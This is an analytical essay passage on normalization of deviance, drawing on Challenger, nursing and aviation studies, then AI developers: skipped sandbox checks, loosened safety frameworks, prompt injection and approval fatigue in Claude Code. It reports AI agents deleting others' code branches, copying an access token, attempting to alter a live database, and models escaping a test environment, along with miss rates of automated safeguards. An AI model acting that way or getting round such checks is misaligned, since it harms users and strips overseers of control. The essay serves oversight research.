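The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a source for the pressure in a 1997 paper. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* treats that paper as the start of drift theory. Rasmussen pictured work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation runs out of money; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both tend to push work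 towards the third. People feel cost and effort every day, but they usually can't see how close an accident is. Having several layers of protection can make this worse, because skipping one has no visible effect.

Nobody in this model wants an accident, and moving within the space is not in itself a fault. The problem is that people can't tell from their daily routine when to stop.

René Amalberti, a French physician who studies safety, and his colleagues described in 2006 how violations spread through a group and then settle. At first the rules keep people within limits that the designers consider safe. Under pressure, some people go a little beyond those limits and finish sooner. The organisation benefits too, so managers tolerate it, and practice stabilises at a level that the rules forbid but that has become normal. Most people stay there because their colleagues wouldn't tolerate more.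 After a while they stop noticing that they are breaking a rule, and a few start doing things that their colleagues would once have rejected. If this is right, a manager should worry more about violations that have started to rise again than about a steady level of them.

The programmer Dan Luu's essay *Normalization of deviance* describes how software companies pass such habits on. A new employee is shocked by a practice, and longer-serving colleagues reply that they know about it and are concerned. The employee gets used to it and gives the next newcomer the same answer. The essay also describes a widely used tool for software tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Programmers use it to rerun a failed test and record a pass if any attempt succeeds. When Luu asked colleagues from three companies what the tool did, they all guessed that it reported a failure if any attempt failed,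 so they had weakened a check without knowing it. These anecdotes from unnamed companies show how a habit can spread, but not how often it does.

### How strong the evidence is

To find out whether the idea holds outside spaceflight, Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and selected 33 works on industries including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. They found seven recurring themes. The central one was that people get used to a risk, and the others were production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and how well organisations respond to early warnings. They arranged the themes in a loop, in which a deviation that does no harm makes the risk feel smaller and the next deviation more likely.

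The themes appeared across the main groups of industries, though unevenly. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health-care papers. Only three of those discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and processing plants.

The review is weak evidence that drift is common. Of the 33 works, 21 relied on secondary data, and many of the others were case studies, often of accidents. One person did the coding, nobody graded the quality of the studies, and Sedlar and colleagues describe their model as preliminary and untested. They found the works by searching for the terms "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", and authors who use those terms will naturally describe something that fits them. We can learn from the review what researchers mean by drift, but not how many organisations drift or how many of those have accidents.

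Sedlar and colleagues cite a more direct measurement. Researchers counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions and found that the number fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The researchers think NASA had grown used to many of the anomalies and had stopped reporting them. But repairs would also reduce the number of reports, so the count alone cannot show whether discipline was declining.

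### Why past success misleads

All these accounts depend on people treating a lack of accidents as proof of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, criticized that inference in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a loss before Challenger. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the safe flights gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

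The same reasoning applies to a skipped check. Suppose that each skip causes harm with probability p, and that a team has skipped the check n times without harm. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly ask which value of p would make the run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate, is about 3/n. After 200 harmless skips, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, we would expect 15 harms in the next 1,000 skips.

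The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The difficulty is that 200 quiet restarts fit a wide range of rates:

| Chance of harm per skip | Chance of 200 harmless skips in a row | Expected harms in the next 1,000 skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 5 |
| 1% | 13% | 10 |
| 1.5% | 5% | 15 |

A team would need about 30,000 harmless skips to bring the upper bound on the chance of harm per skip down to 1 in 10,000. Even that rate may be too high if the harm is a model escaping onto the internet, and no team will restart a training run 30,000 times.

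The calculation also makes the record look better than it is, because it assumes that the skips are independent. Suppose the 200 skips came from ten projects, each of which restarted an identical set-up 20 times. If a set-up was sound, all 20 of its restarts would run without a problem. The team would then have tested closer to ten cases than 200, and with ten cases the upper bound is about 26%.

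It also assumes that conditions stay the same. NASA's earlier flights gave little evidence of how an O-ring would behave at 36°F. In AI development, conditions change on purpose because each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. This year's model may find a gap in a sandbox that last year's could not. The old model's 200 uneventful restarts are then very weak evidence about the new one, and the count should start again from nearly zero. The danger is real, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

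Somebody must also be able to notice the harm. If a model sent data out of its sandbox and nobody was watching the traffic, the team would count that run as a success.

A record with no accidents may even contain warnings. Feynman pointed out that the designers never meant the O-rings to erode, so erosion showed that something was wrong even when the shuttle returned safely. One ring had eroded a third of the way to failure, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. No engineer would call that bridge safe just because it was still standing. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it logged a model's failed attempt to escape the sandbox and recorded the run as harmless.

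Feynman compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because engineers analysed the damage each time and sincerely believed it was safe to fly. She is probably right about their motives, but their analysis still relied partly on earlier successes, which were weak evidence that the next flight would be safe.

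### Drift at AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these disasters and then look for them at AI developers:

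- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle. People who want to delay a release have to show that it is dangerous, when others should have to show that it is safe.
- **False assurance from prior success.** A model passes its evaluations and causes no visible disaster, and the company concludes that both the model and the evaluations are good.
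- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information, so a worrying test result may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write, run and enforce most of their own evaluations, much as Boeing's employees did safety work that the American aviation regulator was meant to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues also claim that a company can drift while following every rule. The Challenger disaster shows how this could happen, since NASA completed its reviews and signed its waivers. Suppose an AI developer requires a safety review whenever a model scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability. A new model scores 52, the reviewers find nothing alarming, and the company raises the limit to 55. A year later, after a similar review, it raises the limit to 60. Staff have done every required review,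 so a record of deviations would be empty. A low number of deviations therefore does not prove that standards have held.

But if both broken rules and obeyed rules can be signs of drift, it is hard to say what evidence would count against drift. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that revised safety policies and the departures of safety researchers also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. One partial test they suggest is whether policy changes follow new safety information or competitors' moves.

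Their evidence also only partly supports their argument. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They cite Sedlar and colleagues' review as a sign that drift comes from the way organisations manage risk under competition, but the review cannot support that claim. They cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies, but three were published in 2018 or earlier and so cannot describe how those companies decide on releases today. They also concede that AI developers are more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was, although they doubt that awareness is enough.

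The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes with approval in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He worries that companies let AI systems take important actions based on unreliable outputs. The risk is greatest when an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. They relax and sometimes stop having a person review the actions.

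Attackers make past success even less informative than the 3/n calculation suggests because, unlike a faulty O-ring, they can wait until a system controls something worth stealing. A thousand safe actions before anyone tried to attack the system are weak evidence of how it will handle the first serious attempt. Rehberger does not establish how many companies have dropped human review, or whether that review was useful. If approval fatigue had already led people to click "yes" to everything, a company might have lost little by removing the step, and the fault would lie partly in the rule that required it.

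### The hindsight objection

Sceptics can reply that "drift" is just ordinary adaptation that happened to end badly. After an accident, almost any series of small adjustments looks like a slide towards it. Vaughan found this bias in the work of the Challenger commission. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed launching. It examined risk charts only for the boosters, where the words "acceptable risk" looked damning, but NASA used the same words for other parts of the shuttle. The commission also reported that a technician had called the joint design unacceptable in 1977, but he had written that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He later helped to improve it.

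Dekker's complaint about accident studies also applies to Vaughan's study. She studied the boosters because one of them failed, but NASA accepted anomalies in many parts on every mission, and most of those anomalies never destroyed a shuttle.

The best reply is to find drift where there was no accident. Feynman did this when he examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He wanted to know whether the weaknesses behind the booster failure existed elsewhere in NASA. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. Then it allowed certain turbine blades to run at full power for up to 1,375 seconds, which left no safety margin because inspectors had already found cracks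 at that point. Finally, it counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely, although the aviation regulator treated any crack as a failure.

Anyone with the files could have seen this decline without knowing how any flight would end, though the files could not show that the relaxed rule was dangerous. Feynman granted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he pointed out that only three engines had run for long with cracked blades. NASA had relaxed the rule before it had the evidence to justify the change.

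The reason for relaxing a rule matters more than how often people have deviated from it. If the sandbox teams stopped doing the check because tests showed that another system covered the same connections, that reason would have been just as good before the first skip. If they can point only to 200 restarts without incident, they had no such reason when they began, and those restarts have given them little reason since.

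## How can the two explanations be told apart?

Managers seldom know why people began skipping a check, so they have to infer the reason from who deviates, when, how openly, and what they do instead. Each clue can help distinguish a flawed rule from declining discipline, but it can also mislead a manager who relies on it alone.

### Whether people can follow the rule

A manager should first find out whether anyone could follow the rule with the time, tools and training that the organisation provides. If nobody could, the deviation is not evidence of declining discipline, because even the most disciplined person would have deviated. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason writes that the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant had a task beyond their experience and competence, which made violations inevitable. Some violations, such as disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, were part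 of the plan for the test they were running.

Most cases are less clear, because people can follow the rule but only with extra time or effort. Tucker et al. describe an experiment in which nurses had to give a simulated patient eight units of insulin but had the wrong syringes at their work station. They could walk to a distant store for the right ones or convert the dose for the syringes they had. In one set of conditions, 26% of the nurses converted the dose, and 22% of those got it wrong and gave ten times the dose. Every nurse in the experiment could have walked to the store, but it is less clear whether a nurse with six or seven real patients could do so every time.

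In their main study, from 2020, Tucker et al. asked 4,741 nurses at 63 American hospitals how often their unit had operational failures, such as missing supplies or colleagues unavailable to help. They also asked how often staff used workarounds, such as taking supplies from another unit or marking a routine laboratory test as urgent. For 262 units at 56 of the hospitals, they could match the answers with audits of pressure injuries (bedsores). Nurses can often prevent bedsores by turning patients every two hours, but this takes time.

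Workarounds alone did not predict pressure injuries. A link appeared only when the researchers took operational failures into account. On units where failures were rare, an increase of one standard deviation in the workaround score went with about 50% more injuries per patient. On units where failures were common, there was no clear relationship. The averages show the same pattern when the units are split at the median on both scores:

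| Pressure injuries per 1,000 patients | Few workarounds | Many workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Few operational failures | 16 | 23 |
| Many operational failures | 26 | 25 |

This implies that managers should look for obstacles before drawing any conclusion from the number of workarounds. Where nurses mostly had what they needed, units with frequent workarounds gave worse care, which fits the declining-discipline explanation. The number of workarounds was almost uninformative where nurses often lacked what they needed, and even units with few workarounds there had as many injuries as any other.

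The evidence is modest, though. The effect on units with few failures only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The researchers adjusted for nursing hours and for how responsive nurses found their managers, but something else about a unit may have caused both the workarounds and the injuries. They asked about missing supplies, equipment, medicines and help, but not about bad rules. Staff on a well-supplied unit may still have to fill in a pointless form, so a lack of operational failures doesn't prove that they could reasonably follow every rule.

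### Where the deviations cluster

If several unrelated teams skip the same step of a checklist and complete the rest, something is probably wrong with that step. If one team skips steps that all the other teams complete, the cause more likely lies with the team.

Some research suggests that deviations usually depend more on the procedure than on the worker. Mitchell's *Worker safety goes beyond human error* summarises a study by Joseph Hendricks and Camille Peres of workers in high-risk industries. The quality of a procedure predicted deviations better than workers' experience or attitudes did. But the workers themselves rated the quality, and someone who has lost patience with rules may rate every procedure badly. Workers also deviated less if they valued compliance, found procedures useful and had fewer years in the job.

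Cockpit audits show how hard it can be to interpret a cluster of deviations. Observers sit behind the crew on ordinary flights and record errors, including intentional departures from procedure. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) analysed 700 observations from the US Air Force's transport command and found at least one intentional departure on 40% of flights. It proposes treating such departures as a sign that the process is flawed. A rate that high rules out a handful of reckless pilots as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out declining discipline, because routine violations also spread until nearly everyone commits them.

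*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that crews who broke a procedure on purpose were two to three times as likely to make other, unintentional errors or to mismanage threats to the flight. This seems to suggest that the crews are at fault. The Government of Alberta's *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* repeats the finding but attributes intentional departures mostly to poor procedures, training, working conditions or pressure. Either explanation could be right, because a careless crew or a difficult flight would produce both intentional departures and unintentional errors. To tell the explanations apart, an auditor would have to watch the same crew on different routes and different crews on the same route.

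An AI developer would face the same problem. One team may account for most of the skipped sandbox checks because it is careless, or because it does all the largest runs and so encounters the crashing tool more often than other teams. Everyone may skip a step only because it is the most tedious one on the list.

### Openness and substitutes

People who think a deviation is justified have little reason to hide it from the person who wrote the rule, and may even complain to her, while people who know they are cutting corners have more reason to keep quiet. But fear of punishment can lead people to hide sensible adaptations too. Employees practised shadow security, for example, mostly out of sight.

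Openness can be just as misleading, because people see no reason to hide a deviation that has come to seem normal. As Barkett and colleagues point out, NASA's engineers documented the O-ring erosion openly. A false record is better evidence than silence, because a team that talks freely about skipping the sandbox check but records it as done knows that somebody would object.

It also helps to know whether people put another protection in place, as in shadow security. A substitute suggests that they still care about the danger, but it may not work. If the substitute is a script that a team wrote a year ago and has never looked at since, the team may no longer care either.

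To judge whether a deviation keeps the protection, someone has to know what each step is for. Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, in *Performance Analysis Technique*, propose a method and try it on the task of draining a column attached to a tank on an offshore oil platform. They filmed three performances in a training simulator and marked each step that the worker skipped, did out of order or did wrongly. They then traced each step upwards to the task it served, the purpose of the whole operation and the safety of the platform.

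The researchers reached different conclusions about two of the deviations. The worker closed two valves in the wrong order, but this still isolated the column, so the researchers judged the deviation acceptable and suggested that the company might allow either order. The worker also opened a vent valve quickly, when the procedure said to open it slowly. The gas came out and the task succeeded, but fast venting could injure the worker or damage the valve, so the researchers suggested training, clearer instructions or a device that prevents fast opening.

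In a single task, the worker had shown that one line of the procedure was too strict and had broken another that was sound. The method has been tested only in this small trial, and its result depends on the analyst knowing every purpose of a step. It also cannot explain why the worker opened the valve quickly. He may have been in a hurry or may never have learned the reason for the rule.

### Deadlines and removed obstacles

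If people skip a check mainly when a deadline is near, production pressure is a likely cause. They evidently know how to do the check, because they do it in quieter weeks. But a deadline can also make a rule unworkable. If the check takes three hours and the release plan leaves one, no team can comply with both, and the fault lies with the plan or with the length of the check. A steady rate of skipping doesn't prove that discipline is sound either, because once skipping the check has become fully habitual, people do it in quiet weeks too.

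The most informative test is to remove the obstacle and see whether the deviations stop, because the manager then intervenes instead of only observing. *Human Factors Evaluation of the Use of Workarounds Among Obstetric Nurses* gives some reason to expect they would stop. In that survey, 97% of the nurses said they preferred to follow procedures when possible, and 79% said that problems with technology interfered with their work. However, such a preference is easy to claim, and few nurses would tell a researcher the opposite.

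Tucker et al. are more cautious and warn that reducing operational failures doesn't guarantee fewer workarounds, since some units in their study had few failures and many workarounds. If deviations continue after a repair, people may be keeping a habit they formed while the tool was broken, they may not have heard that it works again, or there may be a second obstacle that nobody has noticed. A fall in deviations can also mislead, because people may behave better for a few weeks after managers take an interest. A developer could allow for this by repairing the tool for half of its teams first and comparing them with the rest.

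### An invented log

Suppose an AI developer records 400 training runs, notes whether the checking tool was working before each one, and finds that its teams skipped the sandbox check 120 times.

| Situation | Runs | Checks skipped | Share skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool down | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Tool working, just before a release | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Tool working, at other times | 240 | 6 | 2.5% |
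| All runs | 400 | 120 | 30% |

Teams skipped the check before 120 of 400 runs, or 30%, but the rate differed sharply depending on whether the tool was working. They skipped it before 90 of the 100 runs when the tool was down and 30 of the 300 runs when it worked. Three-quarters of the skips therefore happened during the outage, so an obstacle explains most of the problem. If a repair reduced the skip rate for those 100 runs to 10%, the same as when the tool worked, the total would fall from 120 skips to about 40.

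The manager should still find out how teams did the check in the ten runs when the tool was down and they did not skip it. If they did it by hand in ten minutes, the other teams could have done so too, and the rule was less unworkable than it looked. If they waited until the next morning for the tool to recover, they lost a night by complying.

The 30 skips that happened while the tool was working need a different explanation. Of these, 24 came just before a release, when teams were 16 times as likely to skip the check as at other times, which suggests production pressure. The other six are few enough to be ordinary forgetfulness. The log therefore supports both explanations, for different deviations, and the developer needs to repair the tool and also keep teams from skipping the check before releases.

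The manager would need more information before blaming the teams for the 24 skips. The release schedule may have left no time for the check, or one team may have been responsible for nearly all the skips. The timing of the skips matters too, because "declining" discipline implies a change over time. Suppose the 60 runs came from four releases with 15 runs each. If teams skipped 2, 4, 7 and then 11 checks, skipping was becoming more common. If they skipped six before every release, the rate was stable, and the teams may never have followed the rule under pressure.

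The log doesn't show how dangerous the skips were. Even if all 120 ended without harm, the 3/n calculation would still allow a harm rate of up to one in 40.

### Combining weaker signs

Many managers have no such log and must rely on a few uncertain signs. Bayes' rule is a way to combine them. The manager starts with the odds that the rule is flawed and not that discipline is declining. For each sign, she estimates how likely it would be under each explanation and divides the first figure by the second. The result is called a likelihood ratio. She then multiplies:

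final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose she considers both explanations equally likely at first, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. She then observes three signs and makes these guesses:

| Sign | Chance if the rule is flawed | Chance if discipline is declining | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips cluster at one step | 70% | 30% | 7/3 |
| The team uses a substitute check | 60% | 20% | 3 |
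| Skips rise before deadlines | 30% | 70% | 3/7 |

The final odds are 1 × 7/3 × 3 × 3/7 = 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of a flawed rule. That is a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

The clustering and the deadlines cancel each other out, so the conclusion depends entirely on the substitute check. The percentages are guesses, and if she had put the chance of a substitute check under declining discipline at 40% instead of 20%, the answer would have been 60%. That is the guess she should try to verify.

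Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent under each explanation, and these signs may not be. A team that skips only one step has just one thing to replace, so it may be more likely to write a substitute whatever its reason for skipping. A manager who treats overlapping signs as separate evidence will be too confident. Suppose that among teams that skip a single step, 60% would use a substitute if the rule were flawed and 40% if discipline were declining. The second ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of a flawed rule falls from 75% to 60%. If substitutes were equally common under both explanations, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would return to 50%.

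The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true. Suppose the manager adds a third possibility, that both causes are at work, and gives all three the same starting probability. She guesses that if both causes were at work, the chances of the three signs would be 60%, 50% and 60%. Multiplying the chances for each possibility gives:

- flawed rule alone: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126
- declining discipline alone: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042
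- both: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.180

Dividing each by their sum, 0.348, gives probabilities of 36%, 12% and 52%. The probability that a flawed rule is the only cause has fallen from 75% to 36%, although the manager has seen no new evidence. Counting the case with both causes, the chance that the rule is flawed is 88% and the chance that discipline is declining is 64%. If she had stopped at the first answer, she would have repaired the rule and probably missed the decline in discipline.

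### How a flawed rule can spread disregard

Both causes contributed to one of the most common deviations in aviation. If an aircraft is still unstable below a certain height (for example, flying too fast), airline policy requires the crew to break off the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews go around after only about 3% of unstable approaches.

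Their surveys of 2,340 pilots and 128 managers supported both explanations. Pilots did not think the criteria for a go-around were realistic. Managers were mostly disengaged from the problem and underestimated the risk, and the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal. Part of the evidence about managers is weak, because only 19% of those who opened the managers' survey completed it. The researchers took this as a sign of disengagement, but it also means that the 128 who answered may be unusual.

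The rule was too broad but still important. Blajev and Curtis thought that existing guidance might call for go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and go-arounds are themselves risky, with crews reporting a potentially hazardous outcome in one of every ten. Yet a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommended revising the criteria and managing compliance more actively, with targets and non-punitive follow-up whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach.

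The Flight Safety Foundation, which commissioned the project, says that the gap between official policy and actual practice has harmful side effects. One could be a general disregard for rules. If a pilot often lands from unstable approaches and nobody objects, he learns that he can ignore a written limit. He may then take the next limit less seriously, even if that one is always right. At an AI developer, a team that skips a broken sandbox check every week, with its manager's knowledge, may learn that it can skip mandatory steps. When it later skips a code review that works well, the log will look like evidence of declining discipline, although the problem began with the broken sandbox check.

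Direct evidence for this process is scarce. The cockpit audits are consistent with it, since crews who broke one procedure on purpose made more errors elsewhere, but those other errors were unintentional and the crews may already have differed from other crews. A proper test would track compliance with sound rules before and after an organisation repaired a flawed one. Until then, it seems sensible to repair the flawed rule first, because managers who enforce a rule everyone knows is broken may lose support for the other rules.

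### Whether revisions follow safety or competition

None of these tests will detect a decline if managers loosen a rule before anyone has to break it, as in the earlier example of a developer that keeps raising the score at which a model needs review. For such cases, Barkett and colleagues propose looking at when a developer revises its policies. Revisions should follow new safety information, such as an incident or a surprising evaluation, if the developer is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance.

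Researchers would code whether each revision loosened or tightened the policy, then compare its date with the dates of both kinds of event. Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to make the language more permissive over time and to entrench clauses that let a developer adjust to its competitors. They expect that learning would instead qualify or strengthen the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They call the test only a "partial discriminator" and leave it to future research.

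Nobody appears to have run this test yet. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) completed the first half by coding the direction of changes. It traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of the 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The developers' own accounts of the revisions did not specifically mention 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from one of its thresholds, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

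The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If we count those as well, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes, which looks less like normalization than the 75% does. AI models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and suggests that the people who write the announcements may simply want to promote what is new.

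The direction of a change cannot show why a developer made it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a developer may weaken a commitment because it has learned that the original was poorly calibrated, or the change may affect only what the company discloses and not what it does. Barkett and colleagues predict that learning would lead developers to qualify or strengthen thresholds, but a developer that learns that a check is useless ought to drop it. The timing of changes is therefore the more useful half of the test, but Zhu did not compare the dates of the revisions with those of incidents or rivals' releases.

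Timing will also be hard to interpret. A rival's release of a model that can find software flaws on its own is both a competitive event and new information about danger. Releases may also be so frequent that some revisions follow them by chance. If 60% of all days fall within a month after a rival's release, about 60% of revisions would too, even if developers ignored their rivals. Researchers would have to find a clearly higher share among revisions that weaken safety procedures, and they should settle their list of events before they look at the revisions. With only a dozen revisions coded so far, they could detect only a very strong pattern.

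## What do users' workarounds reveal about AI safeguards?

There is far more data on users' workarounds than on developers' revisions to their safety frameworks. Developers revise these frameworks a few times a year, while users encounter safeguards many times a day, and the software can record each response. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

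Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users who read each prompt had a chance to stop an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some of these mistakes from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted other branches from a shared code repository. Another copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database.

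In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At some point, 62% of users had also either run the program with prompts off or told it not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. By June, about half of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

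Little of this breaks a rule. People who turn the prompts off are using an option Anthropic provides, although Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. People who click "approve" without reading have done everything the prompt requires, just as the employees who added a number to an old password technically chose a new one. A log of their clicks would show full compliance, so Anthropic could not have found the problem by counting violations.

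Anthropic attributes clicking through prompts to approval fatigue. Developers get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, and nearly all are for harmless commands. Each prompt also uses up some of the user's compliance budget.

A high approval rate cannot prove this by itself. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and made no mistakes would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As further evidence, it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently able to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, and even a fully attentive user would reject more plans than commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent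 may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

### Whether people notice a dangerous command

Measuring attention directly requires showing users a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

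The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic had developed to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two stopped the command, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
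| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, so they were no better in the cases where their help would have mattered.

Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it would also appear if the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly people who clicked quickly from the start. The decline is therefore good evidence of fatigue only if those testers were otherwise similar to the rest.

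Fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood what the commands would do, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. If Anthropic had only shown fewer prompts, people might have kept catching about 17% of dangerous commands, which is still very poor. Users who cannot tell what a command does need a clearer prompt or a different safeguard.

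The setting limits what we can infer about ordinary users. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, which could have influenced which tests it ran and published. It reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap is hard to explain by these limitations alone. Even if real developers stopped such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would stop about 54% of them, still far fewer than 89%.

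### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that the rule was flawed and replaced it. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which the automated check lets the agent's safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. If the check keeps blocking the agent, the program goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest standing rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the check. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

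To find out whether the change made real work safer, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to this. An AI model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

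This comparison is weaker than the experiment for two reasons. First, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions had more valuable things to break. Second, the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, about six with serious harm, and 300 auto mode sessions, about seven with serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse per session, even though a much lower percentage of its flagged sessions contained serious harm. To rule this out, we would need to know how often each kind of session was flagged.

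Anthropic's earlier figures for the check were worse. In a March test, the check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so at least some people do read the prompts.

At the time, Anthropic described the check as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off their prompts but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully read each one, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Five months later, it made the check the default for both groups. Anthropic has improved the check since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%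 after Anthropic made changes in response. Anthropic warns that this is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The decision was reasonable if most users resembled the testers, and the evidence suggests that many did. But the new default also affects the minority who were reviewing properly. They can switch back, though a careful user who trusts the default may not realise that her own attention was a better safeguard.

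### Independent evidence on approval fatigue

Other products rely on the same kind of prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 AI agent systems on the market and found that 15 ask users to approve actions as they arise. The paper treats approval fatigue as a general problem but argues that people must stay involved, because a request such as "fix this bug" does not specify what the user would allow, and often only she knows. This is a good argument against leaving everything to an automated check, but it assumes that the user applies her knowledge when the prompt appears, which she does not do if she clicks without reading.

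Practitioners' own accounts suggest that the attention they give permission prompts varies a great deal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real decline may be larger.

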